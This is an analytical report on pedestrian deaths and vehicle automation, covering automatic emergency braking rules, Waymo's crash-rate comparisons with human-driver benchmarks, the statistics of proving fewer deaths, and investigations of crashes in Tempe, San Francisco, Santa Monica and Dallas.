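AAA judged the systems ineffective at night. In 2022, IIHS repeated its daytime tests at night on an unlit track with nine vehicles, and most did worse than they had by day, particularly with low beams. The 2021 Toyota C-HR still slowed considerably, so the technology of the time could work well in the dark. By 2025, the cars AAA tested avoided 60% of collisions at night.

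That improvement is incomplete. In preliminary government tests, automatic brakes on 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 2026). Cicchino found no benefit in those conditions, which account for a large share of pedestrian deaths.

### The federal rule

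In 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires all new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. Some of the pedestrian tests are done in the dark. Most carmakers have until September 1, 2029, to comply.

The rule requires the brakes to respond to pedestrians at speeds of up to 45 mph, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's account (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). IIHS's figures for 2019 imply that about 31% of pedestrian deaths happened on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more. The rule therefore addresses crashes in darkness better than crashes on the fastest roads.

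NHTSA expects its automatic emergency braking rule to save at least 362 lives a year. This figure includes deaths prevented in rear-end crashes between vehicles, but even if all 362 were pedestrians, they would be under 6% of the 6,272 pedestrians killed in 2019. Streetsblog's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) told readers not to expect the rule to save many lives on its own.

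The estimate is far below Volpe's 810 fatal crashes, probably in part because the two use different baselines. Volpe compared cars with automatic braking to cars without it. By 2022, about 90% of new light vehicles already had some form of it, so much of the benefit would have come without a rule.

"Some form" of automatic braking can be very basic. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have now kept a 2016 promise to fit automatic braking to nearly all their vehicles. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph with another vehicle as the target. It did not have to detect pedestrians, though most current systems do.

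On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most carmakers from 2029 to September 1, 2031, because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That is weak evidence that carmakers can meet the new standard, because the 2016 promise required so little. NHTSA's own 2024 rule provides better evidence, reporting that many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided the pedestrian dummy in tests.

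In June 2024, the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the automatic braking rule. That November the agency corrected an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian and clarified parts of the rule, but refused the other requests, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). The group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request.

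### Level 2 systems

Nearly all new cars have some form of automatic braking, whether or not they also have a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise. Cicchino compared cars with and without pedestrian braking and did not examine whether a Level 2 system was on at the time of a crash, so the results for automatic braking cannot be credited to Level 2 systems.

Her results therefore do not show whether Level 2 systems prevent any pedestrian crashes beyond those that automatic braking prevents. Steadier speed control could help, but drivers who pay less attention could cancel the gain. To find out, researchers would need to compare cars with the same automatic braking on the same kinds of road, with the Level 2 system on and off. A low crash rate among cars that have the feature would not be enough, because those cars may differ from others in other ways. Accounting for such differences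 reduced Cicchino's raw difference from 42% to 27%.

### Fewer deaths left to prevent

Better brakes on ordinary cars reduce the number of deaths that Level 4 and 5 vehicles could prevent, and so lower their effectiveness. If *E* is the effectiveness against cars without automatic braking, and the brakes prevent a share *b* of the deaths those cars cause, then:

**effectiveness against cars with automatic braking = 1 − (1 − *E*) ÷ (1 − *b*)**

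Suppose an automated fleet would cut pedestrian deaths from 100 to 20, an effectiveness of 80%. If automatic braking alone would cut deaths to 75, automation would prevent another 55, or 73% of the remaining deaths. If braking alone would cut deaths to 50, automation would prevent another 30, or 60% of the remaining deaths. Better automatic braking, a cheaper technology, therefore reduces the number of additional lives that automation saves, though 20 people still die in every case once the whole fleet is automated.

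Most of the estimates in the earlier sections use crashes from 2017 or before. Few of the cars involved would have had automatic pedestrian braking, so the deaths counted as preventable by automation include some that an ordinary new car might now prevent.

The remaining deaths would also be harder for a Level 4 fleet to prevent. If automatic braking prevented none of the fatal crashes on unlit roads at night and a third of the others, the share on unlit roads at night would rise from 36% to 46%. A fleet confined to well-lit city streets would then have fewer deaths to prevent, and nearly half of the remaining deaths would be on roads it didn't serve.

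The baseline number of deaths can also rise. Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose by 38% between 2015 and 2022, while automatic braking was spreading through new cars. Many older cars still lacked it, so the rise does not show that automatic braking failed. But a forecast that subtracts the benefit of automatic braking from today's deaths assumes that nothing else about human driving, vehicles or roads will change.

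## Crash rates of Level 4 robotaxis

Researchers can also use road data to measure how well robotaxis prevent crashes, because an operator can log every mile and every crash. They divide crashes by miles and compare the result with the rate for human drivers on similar streets. So far they can do this only for Waymo, because its competitors don't publish their mileage.

Waymo's figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Cicchino's study of automatic braking found 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. But Waymo's 93% is for injuries on city streets, and the fleet has not driven far enough to estimate the reduction in deaths.

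### Where the two rates come from

The data on robotaxi crashes come from reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021. Companies must report crashes of vehicles with automation above Level 1 if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Teoh and colleagues explain that NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, but Waymo volunteers figures for what it calls rider-only miles, which are those with no human driver in the vehicle, with or without a passenger.

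Researchers calculate the human benchmark by dividing police-recorded crashes by official estimates of the miles people drive in the same places. Waymo's benchmark uses county data for passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little.

Crash records for robotaxis and human drivers aren't directly comparable. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even the slightest damage. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers often don't call the police even when someone is hurt, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

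Ignoring this mismatch can reverse the result. In the data that Teoh and colleagues analyzed, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. That is 83% higher than the rate for human drivers in the same areas, who had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. After the researchers removed incidents too minor for a reasonable person to report, 64 crashes remained, or 1.3 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

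Waymo handles the mismatch by raising the human rate instead. For injury crashes, it assumes that police records contain only 68% of the true total:

**human injury-crash rate = police-reported injury crashes ÷ (1 − 0.32) ÷ miles driven**

This raises the benchmark by 47%. The 32% is a national estimate for all injury crashes and has no confidence interval. The share of pedestrian injuries that go unreported in San Francisco or Phoenix could be quite different.

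Waymo also adjusts for location, because its cars spend much of their time in dense districts where human drivers crash more often. It divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the miles its cars drive there. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the comparison makes them look slightly less safe than they are.

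Researchers also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides after 100 miles has the same crash rate as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous when compared with one crash per 200 miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The distinction matters less for pedestrian crashes, which usually involve only one vehicle.

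### Waymo's results for pedestrians

In an early comparison covering 7.1 million miles, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The result was inconclusive when they included crashes with only property damage, because they had no reliable human rate for minor damage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered enough miles to test several types of crash separately, including those with pedestrians.

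| Data up to | Rider-only miles | Fewer pedestrian injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 93% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 93% |

The March figure comes from a post by Waymo (2026). Each row includes the miles in the rows above it, so the three results are not independent. Still, the early finding has held up over another 215 million miles.

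The June 2026 figure is based on 7 pedestrian injury crashes, compared with 93 expected at the human rate. Waymo does not publish a confidence interval for this comparison. Treating the 7 as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare and independent events, gives a 95% interval of 84% to 97% for the reduction. That interval accounts for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human benchmark.

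The reduction is larger for pedestrians than for cyclists (86%), motorcyclists (82%) or injury crashes overall (82%). Rear-end collisions explain much of the difference from the overall figure, since they make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Often the other driver hits the robotaxi; in the IIHS data on two-vehicle crashes, other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymo cars 13 times, while Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles twice.

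The reduction in injury crashes of all kinds varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, whom Waymo quotes in its March results, thinks the consistency across cities supports the conclusions.

### The IIHS study

Waymo employees produced all of those results. Teoh and colleagues made a separate comparison for IIHS, using federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and police data from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

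The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all companies, which described 977 separate incidents. They excluded 239 because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving or the event did not count as a crash, and two more because their descriptions were incomplete. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried costly sensors and a company's name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed disputed cases.

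They judged 159 of the 736 crashes certainly or possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these.

| Crashes | Waymo's driverless cars | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

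A rate ratio of 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes per mile, and 0.19 means 81% fewer. Both reductions are well beyond what chance would likely produce. The pedestrian ratio of 0.24, a 76% reduction, depends on a single crash. Its interval runs from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes to 69% more, so the result is consistent with Waymo's 93% but also with no reduction. The cyclist result is just as uncertain.

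The full sample, which covered all companies, had 39 collisions with pedestrians, and the researchers considered 33 of them too minor to report. The numbers are so small that classing one more of Waymo's driverless collisions with a pedestrian as reportable would have doubled the ratio to 0.48.

The overall result is much more robust. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to the federal reports. The model classed 26.8% of crashes as certainly or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's total rose in the same proportion, its cars would still have 61% fewer crashes than human drivers.

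IIHS is independent of Waymo, but Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped write a checklist for studies of this kind with a group that included Waymo's researchers. They counted crashes from their own reading of the reports but used Waymo's mileage figures.

### Two human benchmarks for the same cities

Waymo's benchmark predicts 93 pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. At the human rate in the IIHS data, there would be about 23 police-reported pedestrian crashes over that distance, a quarter as many. Part of the gap exists because Waymo's benchmark is corrected for unreported injuries, but without that correction it would still predict 63 crashes.

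Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used whole urbanized areas. Their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding cities, although Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco itself. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most, and those streets have more pedestrians.

Waymo's narrower benchmark is better in principle for estimating how many crashes the cars prevent where they now drive, because a broader one includes quiet suburban roads, where cars meet few pedestrians. But it involves more modeling and comes from the company under study. Recalculating the result with different benchmarks shows how much it depends on that choice.

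| Benchmark | Expected pedestrian crashes | Reduction, given Waymo's 7 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's, as published | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Waymo's, without the correction for unreported injuries | 63 | 89% | 77–96% |
| Waymo's, with 15% removed for drunk drivers | 79 | 91% | 82–96% |
| IIHS's human rate for whole urban areas | 23 | 69% | 37–88% |

The comparison in the last row is deliberately unfavorable to Waymo. It compares all 7 of Waymo's injury crashes, including any that nobody would have reported to the police, with a human rate based only on police reports from less crowded streets. The reduction is still larger than the one Cicchino found for automatic braking.

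### Drunk drivers in the benchmark

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so critics object that beating this average is a low bar. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not make a fleet "safe". In their view, comparisons with average drivers and with good drivers answer different questions, both legitimate.

The average human crash rate is the right benchmark for estimating prevented deaths if robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers, since drunk drivers cause some of the deaths that automation could prevent. Waymo defends its benchmark on these grounds, as a measure of its cars' effect on the status quo. The argument is weaker if most passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across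 a wide range of crashes.

Removing drunk drivers from the benchmark would make little difference to the pedestrian result. Drunk drivers were involved in 15% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2024. If they were involved in the same share of injury crashes, excluding those crashes would lower the reduction from 93% to 91%. Distraction probably matters more, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while distracted, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers alone.

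Newer human-driven cars are a tougher benchmark because many have automatic brakes. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. These claims cover everyone outside the insured car, not just pedestrians. The small difference suggests that improvements in human-driven cars have not yet reduced Waymo's advantage much.

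### Empty cars, company mileage and changed rules

A robotaxi driving to a pickup has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS data, 48% of the driverless Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty. Across driverless cars from all companies, Jang found that someone was hurt in 44% of the serious crashes with passengers on board but only 14% of those without. By this estimate, empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of crashes that cause injury.

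This is a good objection to the figure of 81% or 82% fewer injury crashes, but it hardly affects the figure for pedestrians, because a car can injure someone on foot whether or not it carries a passenger. Waymo adds that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%.

The mileage is harder for outsiders to check. Henry Liu, an expert whom Bloomberg interviewed, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. In reply, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that anyone can download the crash data, and that the team at the newsletter Understanding AI regularly checks how Waymo's reports classify crashes and has occasionally found errors. Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter, saw no obvious gap in the crash data Waymo releases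 but said outside analysis would be more credible.

Waymo's published mileage still doesn't separate empty trips from those with passengers, but small errors in the total would matter little. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage by a factor of about 2.7 for the true reduction in pedestrian injury crashes to be 80% instead of 93%.

NHTSA changed the reporting rules on June 16, 2025. A company now has to report a crash without injuries if the damage exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it must report only if its vehicle was the only one in the crash or struck another vehicle or an object. Waymo (2025) argues that no human crash data follow the same rule, and it has stopped comparing its vehicles with human drivers on the measure that counts crashes with any amount of damage. Companies must still report every alleged injury, so the change should not affect the pedestrian figures.

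### Why the results don't yet cover deaths

In the IIHS data, police recorded 4,895 cases of a human-driven vehicle being involved in a fatal crash over 222 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 1.1 such cases in 50 million miles, counting deaths of every kind. Waymo's driverless cars had none over that distance. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about one time in three, so the absence of deaths is very weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer.

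Pedestrian deaths are even rarer. At the national rate of about 2.2 per billion vehicle miles, human drivers would kill about 0.6 pedestrians in 271.3 million miles.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how long a clean record has to be. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, its chance of driving *N* miles without a death is e^(−*rN*). That chance falls to 5% when *rN* reaches 3. A fleet with no deaths in *N* miles can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 3 ÷ *N*:

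**miles without a death needed = 3 ÷ human death rate**

At 2.2 pedestrian deaths per billion miles, the required distance is 3 ÷ 2.2, or about 1.4 billion miles. Jackson and colleagues projected a 7% drop in deaths for 2025. If the death rate fell by the same percentage, the required distance would rise to about 1.5 billion miles.

Deaths in the fleet's crashes increase the distance it must drive to show that its death rate is lower than human drivers'. The distance is shorter if human drivers have a higher death rate on the same streets, because the fleet's rate is then compared with a higher one.

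| Pedestrian deaths in the fleet's crashes | Human rate at the US average | Twice the US average | Three times the US average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 billion miles | 0.7 billion | 0.5 billion |
| 1 | 2.2 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.7 billion |
| 2 | 2.9 billion | 1.4 billion | 1.0 billion |

Waymo said in June 2026 that its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, they would reach the lowest figure in the table as early as 2027 and 1.4 billion miles in 2031. A good estimate of the rate at which human drivers kill pedestrians on the streets where Waymo operates could therefore make a meaningful comparison possible several years sooner. Waymo says it has published benchmarks for fatal crashes but has not yet driven enough miles for such a comparison.

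These distances are minimums. A fleet that killed half as many pedestrians per mile as the national average for human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death, so it would probably fail the test despite being much safer.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND made the same calculation for all road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Given a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. They estimated that this would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before putting them into service.

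Waymo now drives that far in less than a year and a half, and at its June pace it would have passed 275 million miles in July 2026. But it has not met RAND's condition, because people have died in crashes that involved its cars. The Argument counted two such deaths as of January 2026. Neither was a pedestrian, and The Argument said it was unclear whether the Waymo car contributed to either death.

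Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure its death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that the rate is below that of human drivers. The equivalent for pedestrian deaths is about 44 billion miles, which would take about two centuries at 4 million miles a week.

Comparisons of deaths are also easy to get wrong. The Argument criticizes a Bloomberg article by David Zipper for comparing deaths per mile for human drivers with the number of fatal crashes in which a Waymo car was present. Most fatal crashes with a Waymo car involve several vehicles, so this comparison makes the company's record look worse than it is. Philip Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. By his count, Waymo had 0.47 deaths in the roughly 127 million miles it had driven by then. At the national average rate, there would be about 1.6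 deaths over that distance. The difference favors Waymo, but it could easily be due to chance.

### What injuries suggest about deaths

When there are too few deaths to analyze, researchers usually study a more common outcome, such as injuries. The Argument presents the injury data as enough reason to expect a large fall in deaths too.

The pedestrian data support that expectation. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. Each of Waymo's crashes would have to be about 13 times as likely to be fatal as a human driver's for the cars to kill as many pedestrians on those streets. Even at the unfavorable end of the confidence interval, the factor would be about 6. Cars that brake early and keep to the speed limit should hit people at lower speeds than human drivers do, which would make their crashes less deadly.

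The reduction in deaths could still be well below 93%. Suppose that 20 of the human drivers' 93 crashes happened at speeds high enough to kill. If all 7 of Waymo's crashes also happened at such speeds, its cars would have prevented only 65% of these more dangerous crashes. This could happen if the system avoided nearly every slow collision at a crosswalk but sometimes failed to detect people in dark clothes on faster streets.

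Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured anyone, which works out to about 3 instead of the expected 58. The remaining crashes therefore don't seem unusually severe. But this total covers all road users, not only pedestrians, and it could rise because Waymo leaves a crash out until it has obtained the police report.

In the IIHS data, 48% of the driverless Waymo cars' crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, and none happened where it was above 45 mph. These results therefore provide the weakest evidence about the fast roads where many pedestrians die.

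### Fleets without published mileage

None of this evidence applies to Level 4 in general. In the IIHS data, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that were or may have been reportable, two of them involving pedestrians. Waymo had 64, one of them involving a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because they did not have its mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

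Tesla also runs robotaxis but, like Waymo's other competitors, does not publish the mileage needed for a comparable study. Lee told The Argument that Waymo is clearly more transparent than Tesla. The American reporting order does not cover robotaxis in China, such as those of Baidu's Apollo Go.

Researchers can compare the kinds of crashes vehicles have without knowing their mileage. Jang did this for all companies that report to NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them from behind, compared with 1 for human drivers. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.14, but its interval ran from 0 to 0.45. This suggests that other companies' cars also seldom hit the vehicle ahead, but the ratio doesn't measure how often they crash per mile or whether they hit pedestrians.

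Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding published a less favorable result in 2024. They matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles under similar conditions. According to Jang, they found that automated vehicles were less likely than human-driven vehicles to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely while turning.

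Those two ratios are hard to interpret without mileage. If automated vehicles did 10% of their driving at dusk and human drivers only 2%, dusk crashes would make up five times as large a share of the automated vehicles' crashes as of the human drivers', even if both were equally safe. The sample also mixes Level 4 cars with cars that a person was supervising. The result at dawn and dusk has limited bearing on pedestrian deaths, because only about 4% of them in 2024 happened in lighting other than daylight or darkness.

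Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the current data would not allow continuous monitoring as fleets expand. Waymo supports stronger reporting rules, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). The industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but the legislation has stalled in Congress.

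## What investigations of individual crashes show

Robotaxis have hit too few pedestrians for crash rates to explain how the worst crashes happen. Investigations of individual crashes can help, because a car's recorded data may show what it detected and how it responded, sometimes to a tenth of a second. Researchers can also use these investigations to check assumptions rarely stated in estimates, such as that a car will avoid hitting any pedestrian it detects.

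### Tempe: detected but not avoided

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test an automated driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. A safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was at the wheel. The road was dry and had working street lights.

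The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the system's own data to work out what happened in the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
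| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the SUV's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; too late to steer around |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using its record of her earlier positions, so it often treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build a new record, it predicted that she would travel along the lane with the traffic.

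The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for jaywalkers. This was a large gap, because most American pedestrian deaths happen away from intersections.

Uber also limited the system's braking. The company was worried about false alarms, so the software held back the brakes for one second whenever it detected an emergency. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, Uber relied on the safety driver to make the impact less severe. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

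The SUV was about 22 meters from Herzberg when the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s², the most the system allowed, would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph and, on Monfort and Mueller's curve, the risk of death from 34% to under 1%. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the SUV would still have hit her at about 35 mph, with an 18% risk of death.

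Under Combs and colleagues' sensor rules, this death would count as preventable, because lidar works in the dark and radar detects moving people. The sensors detected Herzberg at about 350 feet, and a car at that speed can stop in about 125 feet if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². But the software failed to predict her path correctly, and then failed to respond properly to the emergency.

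The NTSB gave the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. Its contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety culture, weak state oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. A researcher who counted driver errors from the probable cause alone could classify this crash as one that automation would prevent, even though an automated system was driving.

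The crash also happened inside the operating domain. Uber allowed the system to drive on urban roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, and its test cars had completed that route about 50,000 times. Counting a death as inside the domain usually means assuming that the designers prepared the system for whatever happens there. Uber had mapped the road in detail but had not prepared the software for people walking across it.

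The Volvo's own automatic brakes, a Level 0 feature, might have saved Herzberg when Uber's much more ambitious system did not. Uber's system switched off the automatic braking whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo tested its own brakes in a simulation that assumed ideal sensors and used 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The brakes avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

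Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when braking could only make an impact less severe. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is plausible, but replaying the crash is an easy test for software that engineers had just revised in response to it.

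### San Francisco: after the first impact

The SUV in Tempe pushed Herzberg underneath and carried her along until she came to rest 75 feet from the point of impact. A vehicle's behavior after hitting someone became the central issue in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

*Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault* (Templeton, 2026) describes a crash in which a Nissan and then a robotaxi hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. She had passed in front of the robotaxi's lane and then the Nissan's, but turned back when she met oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her and stopped on top of her. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her. The Nissan's driver fled.

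Teoh and colleagues write that the robotaxi likely injured her further. Templeton says the public has never learned how much of the harm came from the Nissan, how much from the robotaxi's impact and how much from the dragging.

Most estimates treat a crash as over at the first impact. The Chandler simulations, for example, based severity on the collision itself. Risk curves do reflect what happened after the impact, but only in crashes with human drivers. Applying one to an automated car therefore assumes that the car will behave after the impact much as those drivers did. A driver who sees someone fall and feels a heavy bump will normally stop and look.

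Pulling over is usually a sensible way for a Level 4 system to reach a safe state, but in this case it was dangerous because someone was under the car. A study limited to whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact would miss this kind of harm. It belongs in *n*, the term used earlier for new deaths caused by automation, which most estimates set to zero.

Templeton argues that the robotaxi might have avoided her altogether by pulling away more slowly from the green light, since it was empty, nobody was waiting behind it, and a pedestrian was moving erratically ahead. The car could in principle have detected this hazard before the Nissan hit anyone, although the case for caution is easier to see in hindsight, and a fleet that slowed down every time someone crossed against a signal would take longer to get anywhere.

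Cruise's accounts to the press and regulators left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took the cars off the road, and the company eventually shut down. The omission also matters for crash statistics, because studies such as the one by Teoh and colleagues classify robotaxi crashes using descriptions that the companies write.

### Santa Monica: the speed before the child appeared

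On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that she got out of the last car in a line of five and ran into the street in front of that car, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before the crash site.

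According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

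The claim is believable. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the human would only have to start braking about 0.3 seconds later to account for the difference between 14 mph and 6 mph. But the comparison puts the human in "this same situation", which presumably means approaching at 17 mph too. An attentive parent who knew the school might have driven more slowly past a line of cars at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison with NIEON, its simulated attentive driver, had the same limitation.

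A small difference in speed would have been enough. For a given braking force, the distance a car needs to slow down depends on the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph therefore takes the same distance as stopping completely from:

**√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph**

A car traveling at 15 mph that began braking at the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl.

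NHTSA opened an investigation on January 28 to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". NHTSA (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB is investigating separately. It had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account on March 3, and both investigations were open at that time.

Detwiller and Gabler would probably have counted this crash as avoidable, because their rules required an ideal car to be cautious near parked vehicles and children. But the rules did not specify a speed. Waymo's car hit someone even though it had been driving 8 mph below the limit, which many people would call cautious.

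The crash also shows that braking can make a collision less severe even when a pedestrian suddenly appears from behind a vehicle. Combs and colleagues excluded deaths of hidden pedestrians who darted out, treating them as physically unavoidable. In Santa Monica the car was travelling at 17 mph and could not avoid the girl, but braking cut its speed by about two-thirds before impact. On Monfort and Mueller's curve the risk of death is below 1% at both 6 mph and 14 mph, but they fitted the curve to people aged 16 and over, so it may understate the risk to a child.

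Waymo's car stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to move to the curb. This response was much better than the one in San Francisco, though here the pedestrian was on her feet and clear of the car.

### Dallas: one death, two vehicles

FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* gives the police account of a crash in Dallas late on August 7, 2026. A car hit a man crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo car coming the other way. Both vehicles stopped, and the man died in the hospital.

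Templeton, citing information from police and Waymo, reports that the first vehicle was an SUV going 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Waymo car was empty and traveling at 24 mph when it detected the man about 150 feet away, on the far side of the road. It slowed in case he crossed into its lane. The SUV threw him an estimated 30 feet into the left rear side of the Waymo car, which by then was going 5 mph.

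Templeton reports that police found nobody at fault. Axios reports the same but cites Forbes, which first published Templeton's article, so the two reports may not be independent. Waymo supplied the speed and position of its car. If both are right, the impact with the SUV almost certainly caused most of the harm.

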